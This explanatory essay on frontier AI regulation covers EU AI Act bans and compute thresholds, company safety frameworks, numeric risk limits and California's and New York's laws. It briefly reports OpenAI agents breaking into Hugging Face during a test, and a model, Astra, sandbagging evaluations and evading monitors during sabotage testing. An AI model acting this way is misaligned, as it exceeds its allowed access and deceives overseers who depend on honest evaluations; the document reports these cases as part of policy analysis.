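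The ban on social scoring has no "significant harm" test. It applies when someone evaluates people over a period of time, using their social behaviour or personal characteristics, and the score leads to bad treatment. The treatment must either occur in a context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. A tax authority may use AI to select returns for inspection based on income and assets, but the European Commission considers it social scoring if the authority also singles people out by their social habits. A lender may likewise score applicants on their income and debts. Regulators must still judge how closely the data has to relate to the decision, which is difficult because statisticians can find a correlation between almost any two facts about a person.

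*Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis, divides the bans into absolute and relative and concludes that Article 5 restricts rather little. This is partly because other rules apply to what the bans leave out. For example, the law firm Freshfields notes that systems that categorise people by sensitive characteristics will generally count as high-risk even when they are not banned.

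In *Prohibited practices*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, calls for a case-by-case assessment of whether a practice is banned and describes the Commission's guidelines as non-binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. The ILO's long dispute over strikes shows the value of settling in advance who has that power. But cases can take years to reach the Court, and until they do, companies have to rely mostly on the Commission's opinion.

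### The bans added in 2026

The two new bans are the part of Article 5 most like the prohibitions people propose for catastrophic risk, because they concern what a general-purpose system can produce. The Commission had not proposed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the EU's governments and Parliament each added a version in response to "nudifier" apps, which make people in photographs appear naked.

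An ordinary image generator that can draw the human body can usually be made to draw a particular person naked, so a ban on that ability would have prohibited many lawful products. The preamble therefore states that the ban should not stop providers from developing the technical capability. A provider breaks the law if it intends its system to make such images. It also breaks the law if they are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. A user breaks the law only by using the system for the purpose of making them.

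To count as adequate under the preamble, safeguards must match the state of the art and must demonstrably prevent the images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood. If a provider's filter lets through one in every 1,000 attempts and the best available filters let through one in every 10,000, somebody has to decide whether the provider's filter is good enough. For providers of general-purpose systems, the rule therefore works much like the ILO's "reasonably practicable" duty on workplace safety, even though it reads like a flat prohibition.

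A ban on AI help with biological weapons would probably need a similar clause, since developers can't guarantee that a model will refuse every request. But a single failure could cause a disaster.

### Who enforces the bans

National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the bans. Since the 2026 amendments, the Commission's AI Office has supervised most systems whose developer also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, and AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. It can inspect companies' offices, demand access to systems, and impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a company disobeys it. When a national authority asks it to look into a suspected breach, it must say within four months whether it will act, but it has no deadline for its final decision.

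As of early December 2026, no authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 5. The bans had no penalties attached for their first six months, as CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* explains, and according to the 2026 regulation, member states were late in setting up the bodies they needed. The new bans took effect only on 2 December and carry the same maximum fine as the others, according to Jarovsky (2026) in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

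The absence of fines might mean that companies are obeying the bans, some of which cover practices that were already illegal. Data protection authorities, for example, had prohibited certain uses of facial recognition under older privacy law. The absence of fines might also mean that little effort has gone into finding violations.

### Duties above 10^25 operations

The Act's chapter on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, sets a numeric threshold. If training a model takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses "systemic risk". Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, would reach that total in about a month.

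The threshold only creates a presumption about who is covered. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is not dangerous despite reaching the threshold, and the Commission can accept or reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

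Article 55 then requires the developer to do four things:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to make it misbehave
- assess and mitigate systemic risks
- report serious incidents
- protect the model and its equipment against cyberattack

These are process duties. The developer must "mitigate" the risk of, for example, a chemical attack, but the article doesn't specify how small the risk must become.

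In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice, drafted by independent experts, that fills in some of the detail. A company that rejects the code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in some other adequate way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

Under that chapter, a company must examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must report incidents by deadlines that range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to someone's health. It must also write a safety framework, as several companies had already done voluntarily, and define "risk tiers" in it.

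A risk tier describes a level of danger mainly by what a model can do. A company might define one tier to cover models that give a novice some help with a known pathogen, and the next to cover models that could guide the novice through the whole process. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than the model has reached. Adding an estimate of probability is optional. The company then decides which tiers are acceptable and with what safeguards, and it may go ahead with the model only if the risks are acceptable by its own criteria.

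This resembles the ILO's machinery for setting minimum wages, but workers' representatives help run that machinery. Under the code, the developer chooses the level, and the people who would bear the risk have no say. The AI Office can object that a company's criteria are inadequate, but how well this works depends largely on whether the office has the staff to argue with companies about their own models.

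The Commission's enforcement powers over AI models began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties themselves. The unit that evaluates the models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine a developer up to 3% of turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Amendments that summer delayed other parts of the Act but not these powers (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*). On 1 September the Commission reportedly sent questions about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*). A request for information is an early step and doesn't imply that a company has broken the rules.

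### Why the Act uses two methods

The Act's preamble justifies the bans by the EU's values, including dignity, equality and privacy, and the duties on powerful models by systemic risks, which "increase with model capabilities and model reach". A city that denies someone housing because of an unrelated social score wrongs that person whether it used a large model or a spreadsheet. But a weak model that tries to explain how to make a nerve agent may be no more dangerous than a chemistry textbook, so it makes some sense to concentrate the duties on powerful models.

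History also played a part, because the Commission's proposal of April 2021 listed banned practices but had no chapter on general-purpose models. Lawmakers added that chapter during negotiations shaped partly by the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. They were adding to an existing structure and may never have seriously considered whether some catastrophic practices belonged in Article 5.

The distinction is less clear than the preamble suggests. Manipulation becomes more dangerous as models become more persuasive, which is presumably why it appears both in Article 5 and among the code's four risks. Knowingly using AI to develop a plague is wrong however powerful the model is, though the model's power affects whether the attempt could succeed. Lawmakers could have banned that use for everyone and kept the testing duties for developers of strong models. Criminal law already covers much of that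 use, which weakens the case for repeating the ban in the Act. But a ban in the Act could also have bound providers who release a system with no safeguards, as the new ban on intimate images does.

### A threshold that ages

Computation is only a proxy for danger, and it becomes a less accurate one over time. Suppose that each year developers need only a third as much computation to produce the same ability. A model that needed 10^25 operations in 2024 would need about a ninth of that in 2026, and its developer would no longer have to notify anyone. Meanwhile, as chips get cheaper, more companies will train models above the threshold, including some that are unremarkable by then.

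The drafters expected this. They called 10^25 an initial threshold, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary and to supplement it with capability tests. The 2026 amendments did not change the article. The threshold has the advantage that developers plan their computation in advance and know before training ends whether they will exceed it, whereas nobody can test a model's capabilities before the model exists. It is a reasonable way to decide which developers to question first, and the Commission can correct some of its mistakes by designating smaller models.

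The definition behind the computing threshold treats capabilities as "high-impact" if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models. If the most advanced models improve quickly, a model that could help a novice build a weapon may stop meeting the definition, although it is just as dangerous as before. Changing the threshold would not fix this, and the Commission could make it worse by raising the threshold to keep up with the industry. For catastrophic harm, the definition should describe the dangerous ability itself.

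Small developers can also cause harm with little computation. Retraining a powerful downloaded model to stop refusing dangerous requests may take only a tiny fraction of the computation used to build it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidance, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. The original developer remains responsible for its own release, but according to the Act's preamble, compliance may be harder to ensure once a model is open-source.

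Another gap in the Act is that its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. Harm can begin at that stage. In July 2026, shortly before the Commission's powers began, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The ban on forced labour has no comparable exemption for work that an employer has not yet sold, and a prohibition meant to prevent catastrophe would also have to cover models still in development.

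## The Seoul commitments and company safety frameworks: attempts to set levels of risk

In May 2024, at a summit hosted by South Korea and Britain, sixteen AI companies each promised to publish a safety framework explaining when severe risks from their models would be "deemed intolerable" unless reduced. According to a UK government press release, they also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below the limits they set. The companies included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and China's Zhipu AI.

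The promise is worded like a prohibition, but nobody can tell what it forbids until a company has set its limit. The Seoul text lets companies define the limit by what a model can do, by an estimate of risk, by the safeguards in place or in other ways. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations, meaning to narrow this choice, agreed at the same summit to develop shared risk thresholds. Meanwhile, the companies set their own thresholds.

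### The case for stating a level

Every company that releases a model accepts some risk, even if it has not calculated how much. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of a company that accepts a 0.01% increase in the chance that someone will use its model's instructions to obtain a biological weapon. If the company never states that figure, the public still bears the risk but has no specific number to object to.

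With a risk threshold, a regulator could rule that no model may raise the yearly chance of a $10 billion cyberattack by more than one percentage point. Such a limit directly addresses the risk people care about, while capabilities and computation are only proxies for it. For example, a model that could help a poisoner adds little danger if no poisoner can get access to it.

A common unit also helps a company decide how to divide its safety budget. Suppose one of a model's abilities would add an expected 20 deaths a year through attacks on hospital computers, and another two through poisonings. A company that described both dangers only in words might protect against them equally, whereas a company with these figures would probably do more to prevent the hospital attacks.

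Koessler and colleagues also argue that a limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to talk itself into releasing a model. A team that has just spent a billion dollars on one will find reasons to call the risk acceptable. If a regulator sets only the level of risk, developers can choose their own safeguards and adopt better ones without waiting for a new rule.

In principle, a common number suits catastrophic risk better than it suits pay. The ILO leaves wages to each country mainly because countries differ in what they can afford, and that reason does not apply to a limit on catastrophic risk. A small developer has no more right than a large one to expose people to a one-in-a-thousand chance of mass death. It may find the limit harder to meet, but that is a reason to help it or to stop it, and hardly a reason to give it a higher limit.

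A limit for each developer would not cap the total risk, however. If twenty developers each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the chance that at least one of them would do so that year would be about 1 in 500. American regulators of rocket launches addressed a similar problem by replacing separate risk limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic gas and blast) with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three together. An AI regulator would have to divide an overall limit among developers without knowing how many there will be next year.

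Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set numeric risk thresholds, use them to work out which capabilities call for stronger safeguards, and then rely mainly on tests of those capabilities. They don't want companies to follow the thresholds mechanically, because nobody can yet estimate AI risks reliably. They think regulators ultimately have the best claim to set the thresholds, since the public bears the risk.

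### The nuclear limits

Britain's nuclear industry uses the kind of limits that advocates have in mind. Koessler and colleagues report that a member of the public's risk of death is "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million. Under British safety regulators' general approach, an operator whose risk falls between two such limits has the "reasonably practicable" duty familiar from workplace safety law. The upper limit removes one of that duty's weaknesses as a model for AI, because an operator can't cite expense to justify a risk above it.

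These figures would not transfer to AI, because they limit the risk to an individual. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that killed a million people would amount to 100 expected deaths a year. Many regulators therefore set separate limits for accidents that kill groups of people, and these vary widely. In a review that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 1 in 100 billion, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. Part of this 100,000-fold gap may come from differences in what the limits cover, but it still suggests that regulators could disagree widely about where to set a limit for AI.

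Most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries. Shipping regulators borrowed a ratio of benefits to deaths from aviation and measured the benefits by company revenue. That would work badly for AI, because revenue leaves out much of the value of something like a new class of antibiotics, and a regulator couldn't use it to decide how to weigh such benefits against a small chance of a pandemic.

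### How many clean trials it takes

If a regulator set the limit at 1 in 10,000 anyway, developers would have to show that they met it. The most direct evidence would be a long run of trials without a failure.

Let p be the true chance of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians commonly ask for 95% confidence, which here means ruling out any p so large that a clean record would have had less than a 5% chance. The largest p that remains satisfies

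(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is approximately −p, so p is about 3/n.

A developer with 300 clean trials can therefore claim only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 clean trials, or about 47,000 trials if one of them fails. The same formula gives the clean record needed to show, from experience alone, that some existing limits are met.

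| Limit | Clean record needed |
|---|---|
| UK nuclear, "unacceptable" above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year | 30,000 plant-years |
| UK nuclear, "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million per plant-year | 3 million plant-years |
| US aviation, catastrophic failure no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour | 3 billion flight-hours |

Four hundred reactors would need 75 years without a fatal accident to produce the first of these records, and twenty AI developers would need 1,500 years. A developer with a shorter record can't prove that its model is safe enough, but that doesn't show the model is dangerous, since the true accident rate could be zero.

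AI developers can collect trials much faster if each trial is a single task. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If that many independent trials had produced no flags, they would have put the rate below about 1 in 18,000 per task. But Astra did draw flags, and flagged behaviour is far less serious than a catastrophe, so the simulation is better evidence that Astra improved on Sol than that it met any particular level of safety.

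The yearly rate also depends on how many times a task is attempted, not just on the rate per task. Suppose testers make 30,000 attempts to get instructions for a weapon and fail every time, so the success rate is probably below 1 in 10,000. If malicious users make a million attempts a year, the test results are still compatible with 100 successes a year.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Thirty thousand rewordings of one request are closer to one trial than to 30,000. Attackers don't choose their requests at random, and one who finds a trick that works can share it. A model may also behave differently when tested. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being caught. Strictly speaking, a developer should also restart its count of trials whenever it changes the model.

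None of this is a reason to prefer a flat ban if the developer must prove compliance before release, because no number of trials without a violation can show that the violation rate is zero. Bans have an advantage over numeric levels when an investigator can check compliance afterwards.

### What risk models add and assume

To estimate the risk of an accident without waiting 30,000 years for evidence, nuclear operators list the ways one could happen, estimate the chance of each failure from records of pumps, valves and other parts, and combine the results. Koessler and colleagues propose something similar for AI, using a risk model that traces how an AI system's capabilities could lead to harm. For a biological attack, they suggest asking different assessors about different stages, such as acquiring a pathogen, growing it, preparing it for use and releasing it.

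Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a year try to carry out such an attack, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of getting through each of those four stages. One attempt in 10,000 would succeed, so the yearly risk would be about 1 in 1,000. If a chatbot doubled the chance of success at every stage, the risk would rise sixteenfold, to about 1 in 60. A safeguard that removed the chatbot's help at any one stage would halve that risk.

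The company can now look for evidence on each stage. It could test whether novices with the chatbot grow a harmless microbe more often than novices without it. The main reason for breaking the problem up is that measuring a chance of 1 in 10 takes far fewer trials than measuring a chance of 1 in 10,000.

But the errors multiply too. If each of the four estimates could be wrong by a factor of three, the result could be wrong by a factor of 81 in either direction. Multiplying the figures also assumes that groups who pass one stage are no better than average at the next. Suppose instead that one group in ten contains experts who would pass every stage, and that the others would fail them all. An assessor who looked at any stage alone would still find a 1 in 10 chance of passing it, but one attempt in ten would pass all four, a thousand times the earlier estimate.

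The people who build a risk model may also leave out the route an attacker eventually takes. They seldom have all the relevant information, because companies know what their models can do while governments know more about who wants to attack. A company that must stay below a limit also has an incentive to produce low estimates. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors, which would help only if the regulators or assessors had better evidence than the company.

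Companies setting risk levels must also decide what to compare a model with. Measuring how much danger a model adds to what already exists is sensible, because a terrorist can already find information in a library. But if the comparison includes competitors' models, each company can cite the others' models to justify the risk of its own. Koessler and colleagues warn that every company might then behave recklessly, partly because it expects its competitors to do so.

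### What experts thought of numbers

The survey by Schuett and colleagues, run with the OECD and the University of Oxford in autumn 2024, suggests that experts cared more about whether outsiders can verify a threshold than about whether it is numeric. Its 166 participants rated 98 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). On the statement that thresholds should be numbers or ranges of numbers, 32.2% neither agreed nor disagreed, the largest neutral share for any statement. Of the eight qualities of thresholds in the survey, being quantitative had the least support. The statement that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds had the highest average score of all 98, at 1.56.

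Participants tended to reject a single threshold for unacceptable risk, giving it an average score of −0.67. They seem to have wanted several limits rather than none, because they were much more favourable to separate risk thresholds for different harms. Private-sector participants were roughly neutral on Koessler and colleagues' main proposal, to derive capability thresholds from risk thresholds, giving it an average of −0.08, compared with 0.70 among everyone else. However, they made up only about a fifth of the participants.

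More of the survey's participants supported pausing development when a model crosses a red line than when it crosses a capability threshold. The survey defined red lines as capabilities that are unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The definitions alone would lead one to expect roughly this result, so it is weak evidence that participants preferred prohibitions to levels.

The researchers also held a public consultation with 45 participants. Thirteen discussed thresholds based on the probability and severity of harm, and some doubted that these were practical. One objected that "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability." The researchers never asked in the survey whether thresholds were a good idea, so its results may overstate support for them.

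Experts most disliked the statement that AI companies alone should set thresholds, giving it an average score of −1.43. Under the Seoul commitments, the companies set the thresholds themselves, though they promised to take advice from governments and others.

### Grading the frameworks

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, graded the twelve frameworks that companies had published. Six other companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had made the Seoul promise but had not published a framework, although these had been due in early 2025.

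The graders used 65 criteria, drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of the field can't fully explain the low scores.

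All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Only Meta and xAI published concrete scenarios showing how their models could lead to harm, and no company published probability or severity scores for its risk models.

The grades have limits. The benchmark came from earlier work by some of the same researchers, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. The researchers graded documents rather than conduct, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. But a preference for numbers doesn't explain the results on risk tolerance, because one criterion accepted a tolerance described in words, such as a scenario the company would not allow.

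Vague wording also makes it hard to tell when a company has broken its promise. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. A precise limit is easier to enforce, but a company that sets its own limit can remove it. A draft of xAI's framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, left those thresholds out.

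### The frameworks in 2026

Anthropic earned its top score with a version of its safety policy that it has since replaced. In its original 2023 policy, the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI. It removed that commitment in February 2026. Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses* reports that the company cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

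The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone. Anthropic promises to delay development as needed in two situations. The first is when it has a highly capable model, lacks a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The second is when all its competitors with such models have strong protections and its own are weaker. In other situations, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

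This is hard to reconcile with the promise at Seoul, which, as the British government described it, made no exception for what competitors do. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. This worry is reasonable and familiar from labour law, where countries have tended to weaken their standards when others did. It also supports binding every developer by law, since a voluntary promise gives a company no assurance about its competitors.

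The new policy is more demanding in other ways. Every three to six months, Anthropic must publish a report that assesses the risk left after its safeguards and explains why the benefits justify it. The company must admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from competitors' models. If that comparison plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and a separate oversight trust must approve the report.

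The policy sets no maximum probability of catastrophe. Its most prominent numbers define a capability threshold for the automation of AI research. A model reaches that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that probably include such automation. Anthropic revised the threshold in April and again in July, and conceded that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company had already dropped a sixfold safety buffer from its testing rules in 2024 because it didn't think the science could support a precise figure. Both episodes suggest that numbers are hard to set even for capabilities, which are easier to measure than risk.

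The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) tightened the company's rules in one respect by adding a lower tier of capability levels for risks that are significant but fall short of its most serious category. When a model reaches one of the capability levels for misuse, the company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable based on how well its safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often similar harm has happened before, and what other public models can do. If those models are just as capable and have few safeguards, Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Google does not define "acceptable" risk as a probability and admits that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

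Comparing a model with its competitors makes sense for a single release, but over time it lets the limit on risk rise. If one company releases a poorly protected model, others can treat the resulting danger as background risk and relax their own protections. Stelling and colleagues noticed the same practice at several companies and warned that it could weaken standards across the industry. A fixed maximum risk would prevent this only if regulators counted the total risk, not just what each new model added.

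OpenAI had to apply its thresholds to a real case in August 2026. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, and also requires safeguards during development for a model at the "Critical" level. On 7 August, a few weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, the company concluded that the model Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks.

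According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, isolated risky work from the internet, and extended its monitoring, using roughly 20% as much computation as the work being monitored. It also announced that it would revise the framework. The framework deserves some credit for these expensive steps, although the break-in would probably have forced many of them anyway.

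On 3 September OpenAI released Astra widely, after confirming that the model was at the Critical level. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI reported that the model resisted misuse better than its predecessor but could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage.

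If the Critical level had been a red line, OpenAI could not have released Astra, and defenders would have lost a tool for finding flaws before attackers do. Under a numeric risk limit, someone would have had to estimate how likely Astra was to contribute to a disastrous attack. OpenAI used a capability threshold, so it could release Astra once it judged its own safeguards sufficient, and its safety overview contains no estimate of the remaining risk.

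## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: numbers that decide who is covered

In September 2025 California turned the leading AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks into a legal requirement. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, closely follows SB 53 and is due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws use numbers mostly to define which companies and disasters they cover, and neither sets a level of safety that a model must reach. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing certain dangerous models but later removed it.

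### The numbers in SB 53

SB 53 defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance company, the total includes later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

The law also uses numbers to define a catastrophic risk, which is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control.

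The words "single incident" could matter a good deal. If a poisoner used a model's advice to kill two people in each of 40 towns, a court might treat the 80 deaths as 40 incidents, each far too small to qualify. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a 2026 federal draft left those words out.

SB 53 specifies how severe the harm must be but not how likely, and a numeric risk threshold needs both. A developer that estimates the yearly chance of a qualifying disaster at 1 in 10,000 has to decide for itself whether that risk is "material".

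### Duties with no required level

A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and must then follow it. It chooses its own capability thresholds and safeguards. If it changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. Anthropic therefore needed nobody's permission in February 2026 to drop its commitment to pause development.

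SB 53 requires all frontier developers, large or not, to publish a short report when they release a model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law forbids them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk or punishing staff who report serious dangers. These are qualitative prohibitions, though they concern honesty and retaliation rather than dangerous models. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but only from large developers.

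Some of these duties require little. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's version of the short report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A company could truthfully report all of this for a model that would help anyone make a nerve agent. Large developers must also include a summary of their risk assessments.

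Lawmakers mostly required what the biggest companies already did. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS, compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice, the Seoul commitments and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine called for creating and publishing a safety framework, assessing risks and taking steps to reduce them. CSIS found that the stricter state bills failed, while those closer to industry practice became law.

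Making companies keep their promises is useful because a state can punish a broken promise or a lie without first working out how safe a model is. But enforcing promises also gives companies a reason to make fewer and vaguer ones.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, made the first public accusation of a breach of SB 53. It alleged that OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only for models that had high hacking ability and could also work autonomously for long periods. The dispute was therefore about the meaning of a commitment that OpenAI had written itself. The group's founder called the alleged breach especially embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

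### The ban New York passed and removed

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed on 12 June 2025 went further by forbidding a large developer to release a frontier model if doing so would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". According to Transparency Coalition's *Guide to the RAISE Act*, critical harm means the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages.

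According to City & State New York (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul opened negotiations by proposing to replace the bill with a nearly word-for-word copy of SB 53, and legislators won only a handful of additions. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025, on the understanding that legislators would pass her changes in the new year. The Senate passed them 58 to 1, and Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* (2026). The ban was in a signed statute for about three months, though both sides had already agreed to delete it.

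| | Passed in June 2025 | As amended in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a large developer | A company that has spent over $100 million on computation to train frontier models | A frontier developer with yearly revenue above $500 million |
| Releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
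| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |

The encyclopedia entry *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* confirms that the negotiations removed both the ban and the test based on computing costs. Hochul was most directly responsible, since her replacement text had no such ban. *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (Ha, 2025) reports that she sought to scale the bill back after the technology industry lobbied. That lobbying concerned the whole bill, so it is hard to say who objected to the ban in particular. Hochul's public reason for following California was that the leading technology states should share a benchmark. This argument for uniform laws would have applied to almost anything New York added. She may also have been wary of the federal government. A week before she signed, President Trump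 had issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025).

Companies did have a legitimate reason to dislike the wording, because "unreasonable" is a matter of degree. American courts often judge whether a risk was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the chance of harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a company could spend $200 million on a month's delay and better safeguards, and so remove a 1 in 10,000 chance of an attack that kills a million people. If a court values each life at $10 million, the expected loss is

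1/10,000 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $1 billion

That is five times the cost of waiting, so releasing the model immediately would be unreasonable. If the chance were 1 in 100,000, the expected loss would be $100 million and the release would look reasonable. The ban did not specify a probability threshold, but a court applying it might have had to set one.

New York's experience is therefore a poor test of a prohibition like the one on forced labour. The ban on release worked more like the ILO's "reasonably practicable" duty, and it bound only large developers. New York's experience does show that legislators will vote for such a ban. California's legislature passed a similar one in 2024, in SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In both states, the governor stopped the ban under pressure from industry. Legislators might find it easier to defend a ban on a specific practice,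 such as releasing a model that the developer's own tests show can guide a novice through making a pathogen.

The RAISE Act lost other provisions before it became law, including independent audits and whistleblower protections, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. In return, New York got a new office in its Department of Financial Services that can enforce the law and issue rules. Fees from developers will fund it, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*. California has no such office. New York's could make the duties more demanding without another vote in the legislature, but only within what the statute allows.

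### Who falls below the thresholds

The change from computing costs to revenue affects which developers have the main duties. A start-up that has raised $5 billion and sells nothing could train one of the most capable models in the world. It would have been a large developer under New York's June 2025 text, but it isn't one under either law now. Revenue shows fairly well whether a company can afford a compliance department, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous the company's models are. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the draft that preceded one of the federal bills went further and entirely excluded companies with revenue of $50 million or less.

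Developers can also stay below the computing threshold with quite capable models. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is six times the number of parameters in use at any moment, multiplied by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek's V3, an open model from December 2024 that came close to the leading American models of the time, used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion tokens:

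6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a thirtieth of the threshold in SB 53, which will go out of date in the same way as the EU's. A threshold in dollars would go out of date even faster, because training gets cheaper as chip prices fall as well as when methods improve. If the cost of training a model with a given ability fell by two-thirds a year, a $100 million model would cost about $1.2 million after four years.

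From 2027, SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them. California can't designate a smaller model directly, as the EU can, so a dangerous one would not be covered until the legislature acted.

A small developer's model could cause harm on the scale that SB 53 describes, for instance by helping a hacker do $1 billion of damage. But the law defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models, so the risk from a model below the threshold does not count, however severe the harm could be.

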